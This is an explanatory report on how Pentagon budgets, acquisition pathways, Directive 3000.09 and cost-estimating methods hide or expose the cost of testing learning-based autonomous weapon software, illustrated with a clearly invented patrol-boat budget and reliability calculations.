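# How defence budgets hide or expose the cost of verifying autonomous software

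## How the Pentagon pays for software and for testing it

An autonomous system is a vehicle or weapon that selects and carries out some actions without a person directing each one. The United States Department of Defense, or Pentagon, buys such systems for use in the air, on land and at sea. Many run learning-based software, whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Before troops rely on that software, somebody has to produce evidence that it works, which means paying for engineers' time, test ranges, simulators, target vehicles and data.

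For a missile whose design no longer changes, most of the cost of testing comes before the missile enters service, but for learning-based software it is spread over time. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, phases that often repeat. It reports that members of Congress and others worry that a model's performance may degrade over time. Retraining the model or facing a new opponent can also make earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. Testing therefore adds to the life-cycle cost (the total cost of developing, buying, operating, supporting and disposing of a system) throughout the system's life, and several budgets have to cover it over many years.

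### Kinds of testing, and who does them

In strict engineering usage, verifying a product means checking it against its written specification, and validating it means checking that it does what its users need. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the vessels in a set of test images may meet its specification and still fail its users, if all the images were taken by day and the users work at night. Pentagon documents keep the two words apart. Below, "verification" has the wider meaning of all work that produces evidence that software does what it should, including testing, simulation, analysis and the monitoring of systems already in service.

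Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing during design to find and fix faults. A programme may also have its own test officials, who run trials or review the contractor's data. Only the government carries out operational testing, in which the system's users operate it under realistic conditions and testers judge whether it is effective and suitable. The units tested traditionally come from a small early production run. The government also carries out live-fire testing to find out how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how much damage it does to a target.

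The Army, Navy and Air Force each have test organisations that plan and run these trials. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the two Pentagon offices that oversee them. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational and live-fire testing, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of the most expensive programmes. An office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. Either office can find a test plan inadequate. Most of the money for the trials they want comes from the programme under test, and the offices themselves do not usually pay.

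### One programme from estimate to sustainment

Take an imaginary programme: the Navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat whose software has learned from images to tell warships from fishing vessels.

The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, has staff estimate what the boat will cost and works with the testers to plan its trials. The estimate and the plan together set the first figure for testing. For the largest programmes, the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation also prepares or approves an independent estimate. The amount set aside for testing depends heavily on what the planners assume about failure. GAO found that weapon programmes regularly begin with unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in testing. If the planners expect the boat to pass its trials at the first attempt, they have no reason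 to budget for a second.

Navy headquarters then prepares its budget request, weighing the boat against ships, aircraft and pay. It can cut the figure for testing, or make a general reduction and leave the programme manager to absorb it. The staff of the Secretary of Defense and the White House's Office of Management and Budget can change the figure again before the president sends the request to Congress. This process begins about two years before the money becomes available, so officials set the testing budget before the software is finished.

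Congress then decides. The armed services committees write an annual authorisation act, which sets policy and approves programmes, but only an appropriation act supplies money. That money comes in legal classes, called appropriation categories, each with its own permitted uses and expiry date. Three matter most here:

- Research, development, test and evaluation money pays for designing a system and for most of the testing before full production.
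- Procurement money pays for buying finished systems in quantity.
- Operation and maintenance money pays for running and supporting what the forces already have.

Once it has an appropriation, the Navy signs a contract. The programme manager and a contracting officer decide which tests the company must perform, which data it must hand over and how to pay it. A firm fixed price suits requirements that the buyer can define well. If costs are too uncertain to settle in advance, the government may reimburse them instead. Testing clauses are hard to write for software that learns. GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and so missed chances to reuse good contract terms on matters such as testing.

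The programme manager controls most of the money during the test phase. If development has run late, the manager has to choose between trimming the trials, delaying the boat and asking for more money, though the testers can object. Integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share data and planning, can save some money because later trials build on earlier ones.

A senior acquisition official then decides whether to put the boat into full production and field it. For the most expensive programmes, the operational test office must first report to Congress on whether the testing was adequate. An official who wants more evidence at this point has to find somebody to pay for it.

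Sustainment begins after the boat is fielded and covers keeping it working, including software updates and the tests they need. At this stage, Navy headquarters decides each year how much to request for support, and the office in charge of the boat divides what it receives between repairs, updates and re-testing. No single official in this sequence sets the total for verification. The programme manager comes closest, but stays in the post for only a few years, while the system may serve for decades.

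### The pathways

The sequence depends on which purchasing pathway a programme follows. The Pentagon reorganised its purchasing rules into six pathways in January 2020, and a military department picks one or more of them for each system.

The major capability pathway is for large, long purchases such as ships and aircraft, and senior officials examine the cost estimate and the test plan at formal reviews. GAO put the average expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programmes in 2025, up from 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. The middle tier pathway is for prototyping or fielding a system within five years, with fewer reviews and documents. On the software pathway, a team delivers a first release within about a year and further releases at least annually. A release is a new version of the software, or a retrained model, that reaches its users. Another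 pathway covers urgent needs in the field.

A faster pathway gives people outside the programme fewer chances to review the test budget, and frequent releases turn testing from a single campaign into a running expense. The Pentagon's policies do not yet account for either change. GAO compared them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use virtual copies of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent programmes included some of these practices, but those for the major capability and middle tier pathways, which take most of the spending on weapon systems, largely did not. If testers are not involved when a programme writes its acquisition strategy, they cannot say at that stage what the trials will cost.

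GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven. In November 2025, before the report came out, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure, reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

One testing rule applies on every pathway. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that United States policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The policy does set conditions on them, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, but not unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities.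 The imaginary patrol boat would be covered if its software could fire a gun, but not if it carried only a camera.

Weapons within its scope must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must check that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new input data.

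The duty continues after the first operational tests. Any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. The directive also refers to operating states (searching, tracking or returning to port, in the boat's case) and a matrix of the possible moves between them. The operational test office can direct extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again. That scheme fits hand-written control logic well, but retraining a model could leave every state and transition unchanged and still cause it to misclassify more fishing vessels as warships. The amount of re-testing would then depend on how officials read the word "appropriate". The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests.

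The Pentagon requires a senior review as well as testing. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm, among other things, that test plans exist. Before fielding, a similar group must confirm that the testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are several kinds of operator-supervised defences against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still be tested, but a waiver removes the requirement for three senior officials outside the programme to see the results.

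The 2023 directive requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the older version used the word "ensure". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called this a softer requirement, although "ensure" remains in the directive's section on testing. Neither wording specifies a number of trials or a tolerable failure rate, so a cost estimator has little to price. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes methods including continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, though guidance of this kind is generally optional. In runtime assurance, a separate monitor checks the system as it operates and steps in if it leaves safe limits.

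The directive provides no money for any of this. It assigns the testing to the military departments and other owners of the weapons, who must pay for it from their own budgets. Its only clause on expenses covers the working group that supports the senior reviews, whose members' home organisations pay for their travel and other costs.

These clauses come from the version of 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The update could change any of the requirements above. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary what would protect troops if the revision compressed testing. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it,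 as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. The Pentagon has said little publicly about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Congress may also put the rules into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would codify the review and specify criteria for testing. The draft would give a central role to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress would still have to appropriate money for any testing the act required.

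### Hidden and exposed costs

A hidden cost is a necessary cost that the budget omits, merges into a larger line, defers, or leaves to another organisation. A cost can be hidden without anyone intending to conceal it. The patrol boat can illustrate all four cases.

| How the cost disappears | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The estimate covers trials of the boat's first software and none for the retrained models that will follow. |
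| Merged | A single budget line for "patrol boat development" pays for hull, engine, software and testing. |
| Deferred | The programme moves its night trials to the year after delivery, for which nobody has yet requested money. |
| Shifted to another payer | A fleet squadron provides target vessels, crews and fuel for the trials out of its own operating budget. |

A cost is exposed when it meets three conditions. It has its own estimate, say $2 million to re-test each retrained model. It has its own identifiable funding, such as a budget line for re-testing that Congress can see and change. And a named organisation, such as the Navy office that manages the boat, is responsible for paying it for as long as the boat is in service. Many costs meet only one or two of these conditions. For example, an organisation is responsible for the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires, but the directive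 provides no estimate or funding for it.

A budget document can show whether the cost of testing is listed separately, but one has to look at the tests to learn whether the money was enough. Testing merged into a larger budget line may be fully funded if the programme manager protects it, and a separate line for testing may be far too small for the work.

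## What it costs to verify software that learns

Verifying learning-based software has no standard price, in part because there is no standard test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, told GAO for its 2026 review of AI purchases that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. All five agencies in the review had trouble determining how to test AI before and after signing a contract, and officials at several of them stressed the need for continuous testing. The General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, tests leading chatbots over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

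The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also says that AI will probably raise the cost of evaluation and lengthen schedules, but it does not cover methods for estimating the increase. A 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force had already called for much more investment in testing AI than in earlier testing, which it described as "notoriously under-resourced".

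### What the money buys

Verifying software that learns has seven parts: preparing test data, building and validating simulators, running live trials, equipping test ranges, deliberately attacking the software, monitoring it in service, and repeating much of this after each retraining.

Test data has to be new to the model. According to the Department of Defense, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their examples for testing, and may reserve part of that share for an independent tester. For the imaginary patrol boat, somebody has to collect each image, label it correctly as a warship, a fishing vessel or empty sea, and check that the reserved images match the waters where the boat will work. The department expects much of this work to remain manual even with automated help, and government testers may need substantial manual effort to check what the developer has done. GAO reports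 that, under the Office of Management and Budget's general guidance on buying AI, vendors should have no access to the data that agencies use for independent evaluations, so a buyer cannot just use the vendor's test set. Reserved images also stop being a fair test once engineers have adjusted the model in response to its mistakes on them.

A simulator makes each additional mission cheap, but the simulator itself costs money to build and maintain. The most faithful kind runs the boat's software in real time and feeds it artificial sensor signals. The government must buy the rights to use the software this way, and must employ or hire people who can adapt the simulator whenever the software changes. Testers must then validate the simulator by comparing its results with those of physical trials to find out where they can rely on it. The Department of Defense says that building and validating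 such a simulator could be "lengthy, complex, and expensive".

Programmes do run short of money for validation. In fiscal year 2025 the operational test office (DOT&E) approved 87 test plans and rejected one, and it approved 28 test strategies and master plans and rejected one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the two programmes whose documents were rejected lacked the resources to validate simulations that the evaluation depended on. The office also commonly attached conditions to its approvals, often because of shortages of resources or planned test events. These figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how programmes with learning-based software compare.

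Live trials take boats, crews, fuel, target vessels, safety staff and days at sea. Testing needs more manual work and preparation time as it moves from pure simulation to prototype hardware and then to near-production hardware. Learning-based software also tends to need more test points than hand-written software, because a small change in its input can change its output sharply. If a boat recognises warships in clear air and thick fog, testers still cannot assume it will recognise them in light mist.

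A test range provides instruments that record what the system did and what was actually in front of it. For a sense of scale, the operational test office reports that the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million in fiscal year 2025 towards replacing two ships that carry instruments for tracking missile tests. That sum pays for one ship, part of its radar and part of the second ship. Many missile programmes share these ships, so the cost would not appear in any single programme's test budget. For uncrewed systems, the office wants ranges with safe operating areas, radio spectrum and regularly updated stand-ins for enemy equipment.

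In adversarial testing, specialists try to make the software fail. They might repaint a vessel to confuse the boat's cameras, or look for training images that an enemy has corrupted. Skilled people are scarce. The operational test office says the Pentagon needs more staff to play the attacker in cyber tests, and more expertise in attacks that use AI.

Monitoring begins once the boat is in service. Analysts compare what its cameras record with the data used to train the model, and a widening gap suggests drift, a loss of performance as conditions diverge from the training data. The boat may need recording equipment that its mission does not require. The Department of Defense advises programmes to keep test teams, tools and facilities that they might otherwise shrink or close after fielding. Officials at Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, told GAO that government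 buyers often count the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure it will need over time.

Retraining the software means repeating much of the verification. Depending on what has changed, testers may have to revalidate the data and the model and reassess the whole boat.

### How many missions are enough

Suppose the Navy wants evidence that the patrol boat fails on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000. The simplest plan is to calculate how many missions in a row the boat must complete without a failure, then run that many.

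Let p be the chance of failure on any one mission. The boat completes one mission with probability 1 − p, and n independent missions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want such a record to be unlikely if the boat's true failure rate is p or worse. For a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, they therefore require

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of missions is

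n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.001, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the boat must complete 2,995 missions without a failure. The table applies the formula to three failure rates, with an invented price of $20,000 per live mission.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free missions at 95% confidence | Cost if all are live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $6 million |
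| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $599 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of missions required is always close to 3 divided by p, so a standard ten times stricter costs about ten times as much to test. Accepting 80 per cent confidence would cut the middle row to 1,609 missions. Directive 3000.09 sets neither p nor the confidence level, so officials have to choose among standards whose testing costs differ a hundredfold.

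The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were worse than the limit, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5 per cent of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is easy to misread as the probability that the boat is good enough.

A good boat can also fail the test. One that fails on only 1 mission in 10,000, a tenth of the failure rate the Navy allowed, still has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 missions. A plan that tolerates a single failure needs about 4,740 missions. A budget for exactly 2,995 missions therefore carries a sizeable risk of overrun.

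The formula makes two main assumptions. The missions must be independent, because ten runs past the same trawler on one calm afternoon yield much less information than ten runs on different days. They must also reflect the conditions of real use, in the right proportions. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose software judged storm damage from aerial photographs, told GAO that they expected accuracy problems in regions unlike those in its training images. No number of successful tests in the original regions would have revealed that weakness.

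Live testing is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

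### An invented budget for the patrol boat

Simulation is the usual way out. In the following example every price is invented.

The Navy wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that each release of the boat's software fails on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000. It tests each release on 2,995 missions, of which 150 are live at $20,000 each and 2,845 are simulated at $50 each. The live missions cost $3 million and the simulated ones $142,250, so testing a release costs about $3.1 million. Each year the Navy issues four releases and spends $4 million keeping the simulator up to date.

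| Yearly item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live missions | 600 | $12.0 million |
| Simulated missions | 11,380 | $0.6 million |
| Simulator upkeep | – | $4.0 million |
| Total | | $16.6 million |

The total over ten years is $166 million, before inflation. Running all 2,995 missions live would cost about $60 million per release, or $240 million a year.

The $50 price of a simulated mission excludes upkeep, which raises the cost to about $400 when spread over the year's simulated missions. A planner who multiplies the number of runs by $50 therefore leaves out seven-eighths of the cost of simulation, an easy mistake to make if another office maintains the simulator. The example also excludes the cost of labelling, adversarial testing, monitoring and building the simulator.

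### If the simulator is wrong

The budget treats a simulated mission as equal to a live one, which is reasonable only if the simulated boat fails whenever the real boat would.

If the simulator turns out to be invalid, testers can count only the 150 live missions. Completing those without a failure rules out failure rates above about 1 in 50, which is twenty times weaker than the claim the Navy wanted. If the simulator reproduces only half of the real failures, completing all 2,995 missions without a failure rules out rates above about 1 in 525. In both cases the Navy has spent the same $3.1 million, and the test report may look the same.

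The live missions may not reveal the problem. A boat that really fails on 1 mission in 100 has a 22 per cent chance of completing all 150 without a failure. Testers therefore have to compare more than passes and failures, such as the distance at which the real and the simulated boat first detect a vessel and the software's level of confidence in its identification. Even a good match covers only the conditions that the live missions sampled. The Department of Defense notes that live tests are likely to cover a small part of the conditions of interest, and that a model may react to real-world details that humans would consider irrelevant and that a simulator leaves out.

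After finding the simulator invalid, the Navy could repair it and repeat the comparison, or replace the simulated missions with live ones for another $57 million. It could also accept the weaker claim and restrict the boat to conditions where it has tested the boat live. The old simulated runs would still be of some use for finding faults, but not for estimating how often the boat fails.

Research on robot arms suggests that replacing 95 per cent of live missions, as the invented budget does, is optimistic. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran a small number of paired trials, each done both physically and in simulation, then many more in simulation alone. They corrected the average simulated result by the average difference between the paired trials. If the simulated robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time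 but real robots do 5 points worse in the paired trials, the estimate is 85 per cent. The final estimate includes the uncertainty in the correction, so a poor simulator cannot create false confidence.

This method needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer physical trials for a similarly precise estimate. The paper also describes a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation gave no benefit. These results may not apply to the patrol boat, because they concern a robot arm's average success rate rather than a boat's rare failures. If the boat's simulator saved only 20 to 25 per cent, a release would need roughly 2,250 to 2,400 live missions and cost $45 million to $48 million.

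### What survives retraining

The formula also assumes that the software stays the same from the first mission to the last. With hand-written software, engineers can often show which parts an update touches. Retraining may alter millions of numerical settings at once, and nobody can tell from them which behaviour has changed, so the record of earlier missions then describes a different model.

How much of it still counts depends on how sure the testers are that the new model is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a self-driving car, using a method that combines test results with earlier engineering evidence and makes the most cautious assumptions that the evidence permits. In their example, 69 million miles without a fatal accident are enough to show that the first version is as safe as a human driver. Then the developer changes the software:

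- If the testers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more.
- If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million more.

The last figure is more than double what the first version needed, because the first assessment drew on strong engineering evidence about that version, while the second rests only on a belief that the new version is probably no worse. A small doubt about an update can therefore require more testing than the original version did.

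Regression testing, which reruns old tests on a new release to check that nothing has broken, is the main way to reduce that doubt cheaply. The scenarios, labels and correct answers already exist, so the extra cost is mostly computing time and analysing any differences. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, describes a sequence that starts with the software alone in simulation, adds real hardware and then the complete system, and ends with real-world trials. An update that fails early never reaches the expensive stages. Testers can also reuse earlier results that the new model cannot affect, such as the boat's fuel consumption at a given speed.

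In the invented budget, suppose officials accept a reduced test campaign for three of the four yearly releases, with 30 live missions and 2,965 simulated ones. Each reduced release would cost about $750,000, and the yearly total would fall from $16.6 million to $9.4 million. But 30 live missions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10, so the saving depends on a valid simulator and a good argument that earlier live results still apply.

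### Cheaper methods

Simulating every combination of weather, traffic and sensor noise can take a prohibitive number of runs, as *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) explains for self-driving cars. Much recent research therefore uses guided search, in which a program uses each result to predict where failures are likely and runs its next test there.

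*SimFusion* (2026) combines this idea with two driving simulators, one crude and cheap to run, the other realistic but slow. Across three case studies, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone. The crude simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures, so its cheaper runs did not make failures cheaper to find.

Researchers at MIT and the chip company NVIDIA applied a similar approach to real-world tests. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), they chose what to test next by combining many cheap trials on a stand-in, such as a simulator, with a few results from the target system. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, they found up to twice as many failures as with random sampling and other selection methods. They had to correct the stand-in's predictions because its failures often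 did not occur in the real system. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) focuses on average performance instead. It uses at most 100 trials on a real robot, and a program picks the camera angle, table height and object position for each.

Guided search helps most in developmental testing. Its results cannot count directly towards the 2,995 missions, because the search is designed to find hard cases and the formula applies only to missions in the proportions of real use. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each result by how common its conditions are in real use, but that is difficult to know for a weapon whose opponent will try to surprise it.

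Sharing tools would also save money. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes do not each build their own. If a second programme used the patrol boat's simulator and paid half of its upkeep, each would spend $2 million a year on it instead of $4 million. CNAS also suggested adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk. The Pentagon has agreed with GAO that its policies should require repeated testing with virtual copies of the product, but as of March 2026 it had not changed them.

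Strong evidence gathered before the first trial can save more than any of these. The patrol boat might carry a simple, hand-written safety monitor that stops it from firing outside a set area, and engineers could check that monitor thoroughly by conventional means. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 miles, the formula requires 2,995 failure-free miles. Zhao and colleagues found that testers need fewer than 1,000 if they begin 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is ten times better than required. A similar reduction would cut the cost of the boat's all-live campaign from $60 million to under $20 million at the invented price per live mission.

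Weak prior evidence increases the testing required. The standard formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A method that accounts for prior confidence requires 476 million if the testers begin only 10 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that came before it. A defence programme can therefore partly substitute spending on early design checks for spending on trials years later.

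## How cost estimates include or leave out verification

In the invented patrol-boat budget, ten years of testing cost $166 million. Congress will not see that figure unless an estimator calculates it first. GAO auditors judge federal estimates against the agency's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, which divides estimating into 12 steps. The guide dates from March 2020, and *Look at Recent GAO Audits* (Leotta, 2025) still listed that edition. Pentagon analysts also have the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025) from the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). Its latest version adds appendices on sustainment reviews and on the middle tier and software acquisition pathways.

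GAO says a complete cost estimate should include every government and contractor cost from the start of a programme to its disposal, whichever budget pays, and estimators should document and justify anything they leave out. The law also requires independent estimates for major programmes to cover the full life-cycle cost "without regard to funding source or management control". By that standard, the patrol boat's estimate should include the cost of re-testing in its tenth year and of the target vessels that a fleet squadron lends for its trials.

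### Describing the boat and breaking down the work

Before anyone estimates a cost, the programme office writes a technical description of what it is buying. GAO wants this description to include a test plan that gives the number of tests, the equipment they use up or occupy, the criteria for starting and passing them, and their locations. It also recommends that testing experts help write the description. An estimator can price only the work that the description contains. If it covers trials of the boat's first software but doesn't mention later releases, even an accurate estimate of the described work will leave out the cost of testing those releases.

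The next step is to divide the programme into a work breakdown structure. This is a tree with the whole programme at the top, its main parts on the second level and their components below. The cost of each element must equal the sum of the elements beneath it, so that nothing is missing or counted twice. The Pentagon's template is a military standard, MIL-STD-881. Testing enters it in two main places:

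- *Integration, assembly, test and checkout* covers joining components into a larger piece of equipment and checking that they work together, such as connecting the boat's cameras to its navigation software.
- *System test and evaluation* covers trials of the whole system, along with the models, test specimens and instruments they need. Beneath it the standard has separate places for developmental testing, operational testing, integration laboratories, test support and test facilities.

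The standard therefore has many places to record the cost of testing before a system enters service, but the cost of re-testing is harder to find. GAO advises programmes to organise the work breakdown structure by product, and to count test engineering, rework and re-testing as activities within the product they serve rather than as separate elements. This helps managers, who can act more easily on an overrun in the navigation software than on one in "engineering". It also merges the cost of re-testing a retrained model into the line for the software.

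A programme can avoid this without breaking the rule. GAO recommends standard elements only down to about the third level of the tree, and more detail wherever the work is risky or expensive. The Navy could treat each release as a product and put a package of test work under it. The written dictionary that normally accompanies the tree could record which element contains the re-testing.

CAPE distinguishes the programme's work breakdown structure from the structure for operating and support costs, which estimators use once the boat is in service. Trials of the software's first release would fall under the work breakdown structure and trials of the twentieth under operating and support, so a reader would have to search both to find the total cost of verification.

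### Assuming that the boat will pass

Estimators fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions, which GAO wants to be specific and measurable. If they assume that the Navy will issue four releases a year and test each on 150 live and 2,845 simulated missions, an analyst can price the work and an auditor can later check the assumption. Neither is possible if they assume only that the Navy will update and test the software as needed.

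GAO found that weapon programmes made optimistic assumptions about test results. These assumptions tend to prove wrong when trials uncover faults that nobody had planned for, and the programme then costs more, takes longer or delivers less. GAO compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine". Programmes often blame testing for delays caused by the original plan.

The invented patrol boat budget pays for one failure-free campaign per release, which amounts to an unstated assumption that the boat is far better than the Navy has asked for. A boat twice as good as the requirement, failing on 1 mission in 2,000, would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure during a campaign. For a boat ten times as good as the requirement, the chance is the 26 per cent already calculated. If each unsuccessful campaign led to a repair and a complete repeat, and the repair left the failure rate about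 the same, even this better boat would need an average of 1.35 campaigns per release, adding about $44 million over ten years.

Both sides of a contract have reasons not to question such assumptions. GAO notes that a contractor may keep quiet about risks for fear of annoying its customer, and the customer may do the same for fear of losing the programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) adds a structural reason: the Pentagon has to secure funding for years ahead before it fully understands a programme's business case. Early reviews then let programmes through with incomplete knowledge and overly optimistic assumptions.

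Management may also cap the cost. GAO's guide explains that programmes usually respond by postponing some of the work, which tends to raise the final cost. Verification work such as night trials is easier to postpone than building the hull.

### Estimating from the amount of code

Once the work is defined, the estimator can choose among several methods. An analogy starts from the cost of a similar system and adjusts it. A build-up adds detailed estimates of labour and materials. Extrapolation projects future costs from what the programme has already spent. A parametric estimate uses a statistical relationship between cost and some measurable feature of past programmes.

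GAO illustrates the parametric method with the cost of setting up an office site, which analysts had fitted to 11 past cases:

cost = $82,800 + $26,500 × number of workstations

A site with 40 workstations should cost $1,142,800, according to an equation based on past sites. Those sites had between 7 and 47 workstations, so GAO warns against using the equation for a site with 200.

For software, the usual measurable feature is the amount of code. ICEAA's *Software Cost Estimating* (2016), a training course from the estimators' professional association, presents size, complexity and capability as the main cost drivers. COCOMO II, a public model that Barry Boehm and colleagues developed at the University of Southern California, combines such drivers in one formula:

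effort = A × size^E × multipliers

Effort is measured in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. The constant A is 2.94 in the version the team fitted to 161 past projects. The exponent E is usually slightly above 1, because people on larger projects spend more time coordinating. The multipliers adjust for factors such as the programmers' skill and the difficulty of the task.

Suppose the patrol boat has 100,000 lines of code, E is 1.10 and every multiplier is 1. The formula gives 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 466 person-months. Doubling the code would multiply the effort by 2.14.

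The model does allow for testing. One multiplier raises the effort by up to 28 per cent if the developers need a large body of test data, and another raises it by up to 26 per cent if a failure could cost lives. At their highest settings, the two together would raise the estimate for the boat by 61 per cent, to about 750 person-months. But ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 missions takes a hundred times as many test missions as ruling out 1 in 100, even though the number of lines of code stays the same.

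The formula fits retraining even less well. If engineers retrain the model on 50,000 new images without changing the code, the size of the change is zero, so the formula predicts no effort, even though the Navy would still have to test the release.

The amount of code is a poor guide to testing costs because most of the software's behaviour no longer comes from code. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that data and computing power matter more for AI than for traditional software. For an autonomous boat, the number of releases a year and the number of waters, seasons and types of vessel it must handle would be better predictors of testing costs.

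An estimator could build a parametric model on those features, but would need records of them from earlier programmes, and the Pentagon's records centre on other things. According to *Software Data Collection and Analysis* (Rhodes, 2018), contractors on major programmes with more than $20 million of software development must report the software's size, schedule, effort and quality. For maintenance, they also report the number of software changes and the cost of licences. An analyst could learn from these records what 100,000 lines of code usually cost, but not how many live missions a retrained model usually needs.

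Officials at the Army's Project Linchpin warned that estimates focused on building the model also leave out infrastructure. They told GAO that programme offices know how to price hardware but struggle to predict the future cost of cloud services and computing power. GAO concluded that agencies may buy AI they cannot afford to sustain. For the patrol boat, these omissions would include the computers that run the simulator and the storage for test images.

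Licence fees can be just as large. Vendors offered the Army targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, a price nobody could have predicted from the size of the code. Licensing the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, and the Army rejected the proposal.

### Setting testing as a share of development

Many estimators set the cost of testing as a percentage of development cost instead of calculating it separately. GAO calls such a percentage a factor and gives the example of travel at 5 per cent of the cost of programme management. *Estimating Software Costs* (Jones, 2007) illustrates a rule of thumb that puts testing at 35 per cent of total effort, or 7 months of a 20-month project.

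Estimating verification as a percentage of development cost is reasonable for hand-written software. More features mean more code and more tests, so the two costs tend to rise together, and an organisation that builds similar products can calculate the percentage from its own records.

Development and testing costs can move in opposite directions for learning-based software. Suppose the Navy cuts development from $100 million to $50 million by buying an existing trained model. If it budgets testing at 20 per cent of development, the testing budget would fall from $20 million to $10 million. But the number of test missions needed would not change, and the Navy might want more because it would know less about how the vendor trained the model. Reusing ordinary code raises a similar problem. GAO's *Estimating Software Size* warns that modifying existing software for a new programme usually takes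 more effort than people expect, partly because of the validation and testing it may need.

An estimate that sets verification as a percentage of development cost also tends to stop when development does. GAO asks estimators to separate one-time costs from recurring ones, and lists verification and the testing of software before routine operation among the costs that generally occur once. Testing each new boat as it leaves the shipyard counts as recurring. This division suits a product whose design stops changing, but an estimator who applies it mechanically will treat verification of the boat's software as finished when the first release passes. The guide does not require this mistake, since its rule on life-cycle costs also covers later testing.

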